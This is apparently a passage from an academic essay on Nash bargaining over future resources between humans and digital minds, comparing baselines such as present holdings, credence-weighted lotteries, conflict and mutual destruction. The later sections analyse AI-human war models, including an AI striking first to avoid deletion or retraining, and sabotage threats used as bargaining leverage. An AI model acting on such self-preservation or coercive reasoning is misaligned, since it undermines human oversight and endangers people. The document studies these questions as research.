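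A defender of this baseline could appeal to first possession, the principle that whoever reaches an unowned thing first may keep it. The principle is easy to apply and avoids a fight over each new find. But it favours humans because biological evolution came before computer engineering, which is hardly an achievement that justifies owning so much. It also doesn't give humans ownership of all resources, since they have not reached most of what is reachable, and digital minds would own whatever they reached first.

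Using present holdings as the baseline has this problem too. The human shares calculated from it assume that everything else lies unused until both sides agree. Under a rule of first possession, digital minds could take whatever nobody had claimed. Humans who held 1% would then stay at 1%, instead of getting the 24% that the power curve gives them if the rest stays unused. To get 24%, humans would need a veto over the use of places where no human has ever been, and owning 1% doesn't give them one.

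Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement by asking whether we would accept it among non-digital minds in similar circumstances. For example, the descendants of a country's first settlers might hold a quarter of the land and forbid newcomers to farm the rest, which lies empty, until the newcomers concede half of it. Bargaining with linear values and equal weights turns a holding of 25% into a share of 62.5% in the same way. Most people would accept the settlers' claim to their own farms but not their power to keep everyone else off the empty land.

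### Profiting from mistreatment

The present course has a worse defect, in that the labour and suffering of digital minds increase the human share. In the example, humans would hold 10% without digital labour, and a fallback of 10% would give them 55% in the bargain. The proceeds of the labour raise their share to 62.5%, and the digital minds' suffering raises it to 72.5%. The suffering is of no other use to humans, but it increases their share because a side that suffers without a deal will concede more to get one. If the digital fallback were −0.75, the digital side would give up all the resources to make the treatment stop.

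If the digital minds were still property but had good lives, worth 0.2 to their side, the human share would instead fall to 52.5%. Humans who expected the bargain to start from this baseline would therefore have a reason to put off improving the digital minds' lives until after the deal.

Britain's abolition of slavery shows what it means to treat such gains as an entitlement. The act of 1833 provided £20 million in compensation for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. One can defend the payment as the price of getting a powerful group to give way. It is much harder to defend as what justice required, and a bargain that starts from the present course could repeat it on a far larger scale. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims of special privilege to justify the oppression of many human groups and the abuse of animals. (Rawls, Gauthier and Buchanan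 disagree about how far a fair bargain may start from holdings that force has shaped, a dispute that belongs with the baselines that exclude force.)

How much this objection matters today depends on whether any current AI system has interests that count morally. The Regulatory Review argues that none is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If current systems have no such interests, the fallback for digital minds on the present course is 0 for now. The danger is that law and business practice will stay as they are once AI systems do have such interests.

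### Waiting at the table and walking away

Even if everyone agreed on what humans hold, its effect on the bargain would depend on when humans benefit from it. In 1986, Binmore and colleagues modeled different reasons bargainers have to settle, and they distinguished two things that "fallback" can mean. One is what a side receives while talks are stalled. The other is an outside option, which a side can get only by ending the talks for good.

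The difference appears in a simple model of alternating offers. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide all the resources, neither gets anything until they agree, and each round of delay reduces the value of the resources to both sides by 1%. A side that rejects an offer makes the next one, so the proposer has to offer 99% of what the other side could keep one round later. If the proposer keeps x, then 1 − x = 0.99x, so x is 50.25% and the other side accepts 49.75%. As the loss from each round of delay shrinks, the division approaches 50:50.

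If humans could leave at any time with 25% of the resources, and the digital side offered them 49.75%, they would lose about half of their share by leaving. The digital side knows this, so the threat to leave would not change the division. If humans could leave with 60%, the digital side would have to offer them 60%, but no more, to keep them in the talks. An outside option matters only if it beats what its holder would get anyway, and then it sets the minimum the holder will accept.

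Suppose instead that humans can use their 25% while the talks continue. A stalemate then deprives the two sides only of the other 75%. They split that evenly, so humans end up with 25% plus 37.5%, or 62.5%. The result is the same if humans get nothing during the talks but the talks might collapse by accident and leave them with 25%. Both sides take this risk into account from the start because it doesn't depend on anyone carrying out a threat.

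When humans hold 1% or 25%, the gap is much wider with satiable values. The table assumes that the two sides have equal weights, that the digital side gets nothing without a deal, and that whatever humans don't hold goes unused. The satiable columns use the power curve.

| Humans hold | Linear, outside option | Linear, disagreement point | Satiable, outside option | Satiable, disagreement point |
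|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50.5% | 1.1% | 24.2% |
| 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 25% | 55.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 78.7% |

Satiable humans again gain nothing from being able to walk out with 1%, but a great deal from living on it during the talks.

Tyson (2004), in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining*, objects that the alternating offers in these models create bargaining power artificially, since real negotiators can usually make an offer whenever they like. The point about empty threats does not depend on alternating offers. It requires only that humans will do what is best for them when the time comes, and that the digital side knows this. It would not apply to humans who could bind themselves in advance to walk out. The experiments on fairness address the separate question of whether people in laboratories really ignore weak outside options.

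Humans would go on using their homes, farms and factories during a negotiation, so these belong in the disagreement point. A fleet that could seize nearby stars if talks failed is an outside option. It would not improve the deal for humans unless seizing the stars was worth more to them than what they would otherwise get.

The rules in force during the talks therefore affect the final division. If nothing changes, humans go on profiting from digital labour while they negotiate, and get 72.5%. If both sides first agreed to suspend that labour and the mistreatment until they had a deal, the fallbacks would be 0.10 for humans and 0 for digital minds, and humans would get 55%. Humans could still threaten to break off the talks and return to the old arrangement, but that would leave them with only 25%, so the threat would not be credible.

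The same distinction limits what the argument from consent can justify. Satiable humans who hold 25% will refuse any deal that gives them less, so an agreement that needs their consent has to offer at least 25%. The Nash solution gives them 55.7% if they enjoy those holdings while they wait. The extra 30.7 percentage points come from their ability to wait more comfortably than the digital side, and the need for their consent doesn't show that they deserve this extra share.

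## Taking a credence-weighted lottery as the baseline

The random-dictator lottery is a disagreement point for bargaining between moral views, each represented by a delegate. If the delegates cannot agree, a draw weighted by the decision-maker's credence in each view makes one of them dictator, and the winner gives all resources to the side its view favours. The lottery ignores who holds resources today. If the decision-maker has a credence of 0.3 in a view that favours humans and 0.7 in a view that favours digital minds, humans have a 30% chance of receiving everything and digital minds have a 70% chance.

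If each side values the other's favourite at 0, the lottery is worth 0.3 to the human side and 0.7 to the digital side. For any credence p in the view that favours humans, the disagreement payoffs are p and 1 − p.

### Why linear values leave nothing to bargain over

If both sides value resources linearly, the human side would refuse any share below 30%, and the digital side would refuse to let humans have more. The human share therefore equals the credence. The two fallbacks add up to 1, so the lottery already lies on the Pareto frontier and the bargaining weights have no effect.

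Humans also get 30% with a baseline of nothing, provided that the bargaining weight equals the credence. This is an instance of Proposition 1 in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, by which the Nash solution matches a weighted lottery when each side's fallback is the worse of two options. With linear values, the result holds for both shares of resources and probabilities.

The linear formula shows why the two baselines give the same human share, p, on a straight frontier. If the baseline is nothing, both fallbacks are 0 and the human share is the bargaining weight, p. If the baseline is the lottery, there is no surplus to divide, so humans keep their fallback, which is also p. The credence sets the exponents under the first baseline and the fallbacks under the second.

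Treating a share of the resources as interchangeable with a chance of getting them all has a drawback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is torn between a view that ranks fighting poverty far above animal welfare and one that ranks them the other way round. If both views have linear values, James may either split his budget or toss a weighted coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the budget would be just as happy with the coin. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, is unsure about that intuition. The coin is easier to defend for donors than for the long-run future. If thousands of donors each tossed one, their combined giving would come close to a split, but there is only one long-run future to divide, and a lottery that gave humans a 30% chance of everything would leave them a 70% chance of getting nothing.

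### When humans are easier to satisfy

The two baselines part once the frontier curves. Take α = 1/2 and set the bargaining weight equal to the credence. From a baseline of nothing, the human share is p/(2 − p). From the lottery, humans would accept any share above p², because a guaranteed p² is worth as much to them as the draw. The digital side would let them have up to p. Solving the Nash condition between those limits gives

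√h = p × [1 − p + √(3 − 3p + p²)] / (2 − p)

The last column of the table shows what happens if the bargaining weights are equal instead.

| Credence in the human-favouring view | Least humans would accept instead of the lottery | Human share from nothing | Human share from the lottery | Human share from the lottery, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 11.1% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 25% | 25% | 27.3% |
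| 0.5 | 25% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 42.9% | 49.9% | 47.6% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 71.9% |

When the weight equals the credence, humans do better with a baseline of nothing if the credence is below 0.4, and better with the lottery as the baseline if it is above 0.4. At 0.2, the digital side already expects 80% of what it wants from the lottery, so it has little to gain from a deal and concedes little. At 0.8, the human side has little to gain and concedes little.

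Part of the gap comes from counting the credence twice, once in the draw and again in the exponents. At a credence of 0.2, equal exponents restore the human share to 11.1%. But they also make the result depend on how many times a theory is listed, a problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out is avoided by using credences as exponents. With equal exponents and a credence of 0.5, the human share from the lottery falls from 36.9% to 33.0% if someone lists the digital-favouring view twice and splits its credence between the copies, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

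Lloyd works through the row for 0.6 with a donor in place of a civilisation. The donor has 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The first view is risk-averse, with the same square-root curve, and the second is risk-neutral. The health view would accept 36% of the money for certain in place of the draw, and the bargain gives it about half. (Lloyd writes that the anti-utopia point leads to the same result and cites Proposition 1, but that proposition requires a straight frontier. The figure from nothing is 42.9%.)

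Lloyd sees no reason why a view should lose money for being risk-averse. The strength of this objection depends on what the curve represents. If α = 1/2 means that humans benefit less from each further galaxy, they lose less by getting a smaller share, and it seems reasonable for the bargain to reflect that. But the same curve could describe people who think every galaxy matters equally and merely dislike staking the whole future on one draw. Using the lottery as the baseline would then give them a smaller share for being cautious, even though the choice of baseline exposed them to the gamble.

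Nearly satiable values make a deal far more attractive. If the lottery has even odds and α ≈ 0.0114, the value fitted to Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, the bargain gives humans about 1.2% of resources. That share is worth 0.95 to humans, and the rest is worth 0.99 to the digital side. The lottery is worth only 0.5 to each side, so the bargain nearly doubles the value for both.

At a credence of 0.1, the same curve gives humans only about 0.014% of the resources if the baseline is the lottery, compared with 0.13% if the baseline is nothing. The 0.014% share is close to the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. It still raises human value from 0.1 to about 0.90, because humans need so little that a small guaranteed share is worth much more to them than the lottery.

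### Giving each view a slice

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose a disagreement point that gives each view a share of the resources instead of a chance of getting them all. Plant and Lloyd had each developed a version of this idea separately. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines dividing a person's money and time among sub-agents, each wholly committed to one moral theory. Lloyd's property rights theory treats each moral theory as an owner who can spend an endowment, trade it or sign contracts. Lloyd doesn't use the Nash solution to settle the terms of trade, because that solution excludes theories that don't rank gambles by their expected value.

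In the simple model, slices leave nothing unused, so the human share equals the credence whatever the value of α. At a credence of 0.1 and α ≈ 0.0114, humans keep 10% of the resources under slices, about 700 times what they would get by bargaining from the lottery. The larger share raises the value to humans from 0.90 to 0.97, while the digital side gives up about a tenth of the resources.

If the digital side expects to bargain, it has a strong reason to insist on the lottery as the fallback, because humans who fear the lottery will concede more to avoid it. If no bargaining followed, it would have no reason to prefer the lottery to a share of the resources.

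Giving each side a slice of the resources still leaves room for a deal if the two would use their slices to work against each other. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, and a delegate represents each theory. If each delegate received half her savings, the utilitarian would fund a fertility programme, the anti-natalist would fund a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Each delegate considers mosquito nets less valuable than its own programme but better than nothing. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they spend all of Jane's savings on nets.

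A deal can also help when the sides want different kinds of resources. In Lloyd's example, Kathleen has both money and working time to allocate. If one of her theories cares most about donations and another about research, the first can sell its share of her time to the second. Humans and digital minds could make a similar trade between Earth and the distant galaxies. Suppose that humans get half of their value from Earth and half from everything else, while digital minds get 1% of theirs from Earth and 99% from everything else. At a credence of 0.1, dividing each resource in proportion to credence gives humans a tenth of each, worth 0.1 to them, and leaves digital minds with 0.9. The Nash solution gives humans all of Earth and digital minds everything else. Human value rises to 0.5 and digital value to 0.99, even though the human share of all resources falls from 10% to almost nothing.

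Such deals may be uncommon. Suppose two views with equal slices of the budget consider pooling their money on a third project, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite. If returns don't diminish, pooling pays only if each view rates the third project more than half as good as its own favourite. Rethink Priorities ran into this limit with its parliament software. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* defines the software's version of Nash bargaining, which starts from each worldview's slice of the budget and allows changes that improve on what the slices achieve. Most worldviews had a project that suited them well, so it was hard to find changes that everyone preferred to the slices.

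A larger simulation fits this pattern. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* models a parliament on a survey of effective altruists. The delegates divide a budget among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Nash bargaining and plain slices produced very similar allocations, which were more diverse than those from any other method.

Moving the default to a neutral zero produced compromises, but many of the bargainers would have preferred their slices. In the model with α = 1/2 and a credence of 0.5, humans would get 33.3% if bargaining started from zero and 50% if it started from slices, so the human side would want its slice back and the digital side would not. Slices rarely lead to bargains because it is hard to improve on them for everyone at once, which is no evidence that they are fair.

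Some choices cannot be divided, and for these Kaczmarek and colleagues return to a lottery. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One view values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, so it prefers to save the canaries. The other values it a quarter as much, so it prefers to save the giraffes. A lottery that gives these two options equal chances has an expected value of 15 to the first view and 7.5 to the second. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9, so the delegates agree to do that before the draw.

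The three authors disagree about what to do if no deal improves on the draw. One finds it plausible to follow the draw even when a life is at stake, while another finds that wildly unattractive. They suggest an alternative rule, which is to choose whichever option was most likely to win. It may be similarly hard to compromise on a question such as whether to create super-beneficiaries at all. Under the alternative rule, a view with 49% credence would have no influence on that decision unless its delegate could strike a deal.

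### The moral case for proportion

A credence-weighted baseline has the advantage of not rewarding power. The lottery requires no forecast of who would win a war, and neither side can improve its odds by seizing territory or passing laws about ownership. A view with little credence also keeps some influence rather than simply being outvoted by a view with much more. Giving each view a slice of the budget offers similar protection. When Clatterbuck and colleagues added delegates for the more popular worldviews, the results of the bargaining methods changed less than those of other methods, because the minority views still controlled part of the budget.

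But the lottery depends on whose credences it uses. With α = 1/2, an official with a credence of 0.5 in the human-favouring view would give humans 36.9% from the lottery, while a colleague with a credence of 0.1 would give them 1.8%. Neither would need a forecast, but they would have to settle their moral disagreement before bargaining could begin. Two populations would find this even harder, since each would have an incentive to overstate its own case.

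The approach also risks assuming its answer if the bargain is meant to determine how credences should translate into resources. With linear values, a credence of 0.3 produces a human share of 0.3. Slices give a share equal to the credence at any α unless the two sides find something to trade.

Lloyd replies that a proportional endowment is each theory's fair share, by analogy with a market in which people start with fair holdings and then trade. The main support for this is the intuition that a donor with 60% credence in one view and 40% in another should split donations 60:40. Many people share that intuition, but it concerns money that already belongs to the donor. Nobody owns the distant galaxies, so it is less clear that anyone's credences should determine who gets them.

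Kaczmarek and colleagues also mention two features that make a proportional split attractive in their donation case: the charities neither help nor hinder each other, and the stakes are high according to both theories. The second feature is missing for most of the resources when humans are satiable, because they care a great deal about the first 0.01% and very little about the difference between 5% and 10%, while a total utilitarian cares equally about every part. That makes it harder to justify giving 10% to humans who would be nearly content with far less.

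Plant instead objects that the lottery ignores how much each view has at stake. In Plant's example, a diner has 40% credence in a view that condemns eating factory-farmed meat as seriously wrong and 60% in a view that permits either meat or salad. The diner would slightly prefer the meat. A lottery would give only a 40% chance of avoiding what the first view considers a grave wrong, even though avoiding it would sacrifice almost nothing by the second view's standards. Plant thinks the sub-agents would do better to bargain over time, with the diner choosing salad now and the second view's sub-agent getting something it wants later.

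This objection is stronger against using the lottery as a decision procedure than against using it as a baseline, because delegates who dislike a baseline lottery can bargain to avoid it, as both sides do at α ≈ 0.0114. The objection still weakens the claim that the lottery is the natural result of failing to agree. Real parties at an impasse would more likely postpone the decision, or divide what they could, than stake everything on one draw.

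### A dictator who does not care whether humans survive

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the lottery is not fully defined. If one view ranks several outcomes as equally best and another view does not, the rule doesn't determine which of them the first view's dictator would choose. They set the problem aside, but it could decide the outcome here. A digital-side dictator who wants all resources for digital minds may be indifferent between a future in which humans live on without owning anything and one in which they die out.

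So far, losing the draw has been worth 0 to humans, the value of peacefully owning nothing. Suppose that it means extinction instead, and that humans value extinction at −10, on a scale where owning everything is worth 1. At even odds, the lottery is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 to them. The digital side's fallback is still 0.5. The formula for linear values gives −4.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 4.5 − 0.5) = −2, which is below the lowest possible share, so the human share is 0. A value of −2 for extinction would already be enough to produce this result. (Extinction can enter the bargain through a war as well, but here it takes only indifference.)

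More generally, if humans value extinction at −L and the bargaining weight equals the credence, the linear formula becomes

h = p − L(1 − p)²

with a minimum of 0. For L = 10, humans get nothing unless the credence in the view that favours them is above about 73%. For L = 1,000, a credence of just over 3% in the digital-favouring view is enough to leave humans with nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify the general condition for such results. A view with little credence can get its way if disagreement would be far worse for the other view than simply giving in. Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to this kind of fanaticism as an advantage of bargaining, but a lottery with an indifferent dictator loses much of that advantage.

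Satiable values keep the human share only slightly above zero. At even odds and with extinction valued at −10, the share falls from 36.9% to 0.3% when α = 1/2, and from 1.2% to 0.1% when α ≈ 0.0114.

A tie-breaking rule could close the gap. If a dictator had to choose whichever of its favourite options was best for the other side, humans would survive a lost draw and the linear share would return to 50% at even odds. If the dictator chose among them at random, a 20% chance of extinction after a lost draw would be enough to reduce the human share to zero. The digital delegate would have no preference between these rules if the draw really took place, but in the bargain it would want the random rule, because that makes humans concede more.

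Counting only options on the Pareto frontier is a more principled remedy. If human survival takes nothing from the digital side, extinction is worse for humans and no better for anyone else, so it is not on the frontier. But this remedy fails if survival uses any resources. A dictator with linear values would then strictly prefer extinction, and the lottery would again have a definite value, but a terrible one for humans. With L = 10 and even odds, the bargain would give humans just enough to survive, if they could survive on very little.

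Human indifference can also affect the bargain. Suppose that human value rises steadily up to a share of 1% and then stops, so that a human dictator would be equally happy with 1% or with everything. If the dictator took everything, the even lottery would be worth 0.5 to each side and the bargain would give humans 1%. If the dictator took only 1% and left the rest to digital minds, the digital fallback would rise to 0.995 and the bargain would give humans just 0.5%, even though the lottery is never held.

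Slices avoid most of this, because each delegate controls only part of the resources. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a delegate for common-sense morality who is indifferent between donating a slice to charity and spending it on a car, and count both choices as appropriate. With slices, a digital delegate's indifference to human survival would do no harm as long as humans could live safely on what they owned, which requires that the digital side have no way to use its own share against humans.

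### One bargain or many

Even with a fixed baseline, the result can depend on how many choices the bargain covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The choice about money matters much more on the utilitarian view, while the choice about killing matters much more on the common-sense view. If she treats the two choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which in the example has an expected value of 0 on both views. If she treats them as one choice, the solution is to let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on each view.

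Humans and digital minds could lose out in the same way. In the example with Earth and the galaxies, a single bargain gave humans all of Earth and digital minds everything else. If the two sides instead bargained separately over Earth and over the galaxies, with the lottery as the baseline each time, humans would get a tenth of each, because within each bargain both sides want the same thing and have nothing to trade. Human value would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and digital value from 0.99 to 0.9.

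In principle, the bargain should cover everything at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can do this in practice, and that any smaller scope seems arbitrary. Plant thinks the difficulty shows only that planning is complicated, as it is even for people with no moral doubts. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest limiting the options to plans that the decision-maker can decide on now, a view they call decisionism. On this view, Jenny should settle both of her choices together, because she can easily do so.

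Decisionism is less reassuring for the long-run future. An institution that could decide how to use Earth, but could not yet constrain how anyone uses other galaxies, would have to bargain over Earth alone. At a credence of 0.1, the institution would give nine tenths of Earth to digital minds, who have little use for it. A more capable institution with the same moral beliefs would leave the whole planet to humans.

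## Taking conflict or mutual destruction as the baseline

Two populations that cannot agree might fight, and a fight could ruin both. Several disagreement points can represent that possibility, and they lead to very different human shares. In the table, both sides value resources linearly and have equal bargaining weights. Humans rate extinction at −10, surviving with nothing at 0 and owning everything at 1. Digital minds rate the destruction of everything at 0, no worse than owning nothing.

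| What happens without a deal | Human fallback | Digital fallback | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both: each side survives and owns nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Anti-utopia: each side gets its worst available outcome | −10 | 0 | 0% |
| A fight that humans have a 10% chance of winning and that destroys a fifth of all resources | 0.08 | 0.72 | 18% |
| A threatened harm: the digital side sabotages human holdings, at some cost to itself | 0.10 | 0.40 | 35% |

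Someone who says that the alternative to a deal is mutual destruction could mean any of four baselines. One assigns zero to both sides by stipulation, whether or not anyone expects that outcome. Another is the anti-utopia point, which is set by how bad things could get for each side, regardless of how likely that is. A third is the expected result of a fight, which averages over victory and defeat and so favours whichever side would probably win. The last is a threatened harm, which a side would not otherwise carry out and commits to only because of its effect on the bargain.

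### What a fight would leave

Suppose humans would win a fight with probability q, and the fight would destroy a fraction k of all resources. The winner takes whatever is left and the loser lives on with nothing. With linear values, the human side expects q(1 − k) and the digital side expects (1 − q)(1 − k). These add up to 1 − k, so a deal saves k. By the linear formula, humans get their fallback plus their weighted part of what the deal saves:

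h = q(1 − k) + wk

For q = 0.1, w = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the fallback is 8% and half of the saving is 10%, so humans get 18%.

The human share is therefore an average of the chance of winning and the bargaining weight, and the destructiveness of the fight decides how much each of them counts. With equal weights:

| Fraction of resources destroyed | Human share if humans have a 10% chance of winning | Human share if humans have a 90% chance of winning |
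|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 46% | 54% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The more a fight destroys, the less relative strength matters, because there is less for the winner to take. If the fight destroys everything, strength doesn't matter and the human share equals the humans' bargaining weight.

Goldstein (2025) uses the same fallbacks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, drawing on the bargaining model of war. That model treats war as a costly lottery and is used to explain why two sides would ever choose it over a deal. In the example with q = 0.1 and k = 0.2, humans would accept any share above 8%, and the digital side would concede up to 28%. The Nash solution with equal weights gives humans the midpoint, 18%.

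Humans' chance of winning a conflict and the share of resources it would destroy are unlikely to be independent. Goldstein notes that conflict becomes less destructive as the gap in power widens, as when people step on anthills. The prospect of destruction therefore protects the weaker side only if that side is strong enough to make a fight destructive. If humans had a 1% chance of winning a fight that destroyed 1% of resources, for example, they would get about 1.5%.

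The two sides in a war also have some control over how much it destroys. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war, so a limited war destroys 20% of resources and a total war destroys 80%. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by observing conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on a class of weapons. Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems would have enough of these boundaries in common, since the AI side may have no cities, civilians or territory. A human side with a 10% chance of winning would get 18% of resources in a deal if both sides expected a limited war, and 42% if both expected a total one. A weak side that wants a good deal therefore has a reason to leave such limits unsettled, which makes any war that breaks out much worse.

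The formula also assumes that the sides agree on q. Suppose a fight would destroy 20% of resources, and humans put their chance of winning at 50% while the digital side puts it at 10%. Humans would demand at least 40%, and the digital side would offer at most 28%, so no deal is possible. With those beliefs, a fight would have to destroy about 29% of resources before any division suited both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because test scores don't translate into odds of military victory, no war between humans and AI has ever happened, and some people may think of AI systems as obedient tools and put the human chance of winning at 100%. An arbitrator using the fight as a baseline would have to pick one value of q, and at least one side would reject it.

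If human wants are easier to satisfy, the bargain gives humans a smaller share of the resources but more of what they want. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of winning a conflict (q = 0.1), the conflict would destroy 20% of the resources (k = 0.2), and the two sides have equal bargaining weights. The human share is 18% if human utility is linear in resources, 11.3% if it rises with their square root (α = 1/2), and about 0.35% on the power curve fitted to Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. On that curve, the 0.35% share is worth 0.94 to humans, where 1 is the value of having all the resources, compared with 0.1 for fighting.

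### From a contest that destroys nothing to one that destroys most

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) considers factions racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities. Each faction rates winning the race at 100 and losing it at 0, so its fallback is 100 times its probability of winning. Tomasik includes no losses from destruction, so k is zero. The baseline is then the same as the random-dictator lottery, with the chance of winning in place of the credence. Under linear values, each side's share equals its chance of winning.

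A deal can produce gains only if the frontier is curved. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. A deal could let the welfarists remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many insects. If the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%, their fallback payoffs are 20 and 80, and the Nash solution raises these to about 34 and 88.

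Tomasik describes one kind of agent that would prefer a fight to a fixed split. If an agent values resources by the square of their amount, half of the resources are worth only a quarter as much as all of them, while an even chance of winning them all is worth half as much. Two such agents would prefer an even fight to an even split even if the fight destroyed a fifth of the resources, because each could expect 32% of the full value from the fight and only 25% from the split. But they would do better still to toss a coin for all the resources and destroy nothing. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

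*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a much more destructive conflict, between humans and AI systems that reason strategically, have goals at odds with ours and are roughly as capable as humans. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
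| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000. Salib and Goldstein trace this prisoner's dilemma to current law, under which AI systems are property. A company may delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the state will back the company if the system resists. A system that foresees this has a reason to strike first.

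They stress that their argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, but a Nash bargain also depends on the exact numbers. Mutual attack would leave each side with a sixth of the 6,000 that peace produces and destroy the remaining two thirds, so in the fight formula q is 1/2 and k is 2/3. If the sides could divide the 6,000 in any proportion, humans would get 50% with equal weights and about 23% with a human weight of 0.1.

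Salib and Goldstein also model a case in which AI systems have a few basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans would then exploit the AI systems within the law, and the AI systems would obey, because obeying would now be worth 1,500 to them and fighting only 1,000. Humans would get 3,500, so both sides would do better than in a war. But if the two sides then bargained over the full 6,000 from that starting point, with equal weights, the AI side would get only 2,000, compared with 3,000 if the alternative were war. The protections raise the AI side's fallback by 500 and the human fallback by 2,500, so the human share rises from 50% to 67%. Protecting digital minds from only the worst treatment could therefore weaken their position in a later bargain.

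Salib and Goldstein focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, but they also mention two other models. In a game of chicken, each side would rather back down than have both attack. In an assurance game, each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to be peaceful, so a failure to agree need not lead to war.

They also doubt that the two sides could simply promise not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue for the breach. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that many small trades make peace worth more than an attack. A single bargain over all resources would also be hard to enforce, a problem the Nash solution leaves out by assuming that agreements are binding.

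### Why destruction is not neutral

A war that destroys everything leaves both sides with nothing, but they can value that outcome very differently. A delegate for total utilitarianism may consider it barely worse than humans owning the whole universe, if a human-owned universe would contain only a tiny fraction of the well-being possible. People alive now, however, would much rather own nothing than die.

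Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the exact condition under which a view with little credence wins outright. It covers two options and the lotteries between them, which with linear values is equivalent to dividing resources. Write H₁ for the value to humans of owning everything and H₀ for the value to them of the digital side owning everything. D₁ is the value to the digital side of owning everything, and D₀ is the value to it of humans owning everything. The digital side takes the whole if

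(1 − w)/w > [(H₁ − H₀)/(H₀ − d_H)] × [(D₁ − d_D)/(D₁ − D₀)]

The left side is the ratio of the digital weight to the human weight. The first bracket compares what humans could still win with what they have already gained by avoiding disagreement, so it is small if disagreement would be terrible for them. The second bracket is 1 if the digital side considers disagreement no worse than losing.

If disagreement destroys everything, then d_H is −10 and d_D is 0. The first bracket is 1/10 and the second is 1, so the digital side takes everything once the ratio of its weight to the human weight passes 0.1, which happens at a digital weight of just over 9%. If humans rated extinction at −100, a digital weight of about 1% would be enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that such results are unsurprising in a bargain, since the view with most of the credence has a very weak bargaining position.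 They add that this won't reassure anyone who already objects to a view with so little credence determining the choice.

The threshold changes if the digital side also dreads destruction, as a population of existing digital minds might. If both sides rate it at −10, the linear formula becomes h = 21w − 10. Humans get half with equal weights, nothing if their weight is below about 48%, and everything if it is above about 52%. Between those limits, each percentage point of weight moves the human share by 21 points, because the weights divide the total gain from a deal over destruction, which is 21 times the value of the resources.

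Small differences in how much each side fears destruction matter just as much. If the weights are equal and humans rate destruction at −10, the human share is 0 when the digital side rates it at −9 and 100% when the digital side rates it at −11. Designers of digital minds could therefore decide the whole bargain by making the minds slightly more afraid of destruction, and the minds would gain by convincing humans that they didn't mind it. A baseline that lets these factors decide how resources are divided is hard to defend.

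Adding a small risk of extinction to an ordinary fight has a similar effect. In the fight that gives humans 18%, the loser survives. If the fight instead had a probability e of ending in human extinction, the human share would be 0.18 − 5e, which reaches zero when e is 3.6%.

Satiable values make the result less severe for humans, because the first small share of resources is worth so much to them that the Nash solution always gives them some. On the fitted power curve, with equal weights, a baseline of total destruction gives humans about 0.1% of resources, which is worth 0.92 to them. If the human weight is only 0.1, humans get about 0.01%, almost exactly the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom recommend.

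### Choosing what to threaten

So far, the harm from disagreement has been treated as fixed. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends the bargaining problem to cases where each side chooses its threat. Both sides commit to their threats before they bargain. If they fail to agree, they carry out both threats, and the outcome is the disagreement point. Each side therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal.

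With linear values and equal weights, the human share is (1 + d_H − d_D)/2, where d_H and d_D are the human and digital fallback payoffs. Humans therefore want d_H − d_D to be as large as possible, and the digital side wants it as small as possible. Either side gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself.

Suppose that in a peaceful standoff humans would hold 30% of resources and digital minds 50%. The digital side could threaten sabotage that would reduce human holdings by 20 percentage points and its own by 10. Humans could threaten sabotage that would reduce digital holdings by 15 points and their own by 5.

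| Who threatens sabotage | Human fallback | Digital fallback | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Digital side only | 0.10 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Human side only | 0.25 | 0.35 | 45% |
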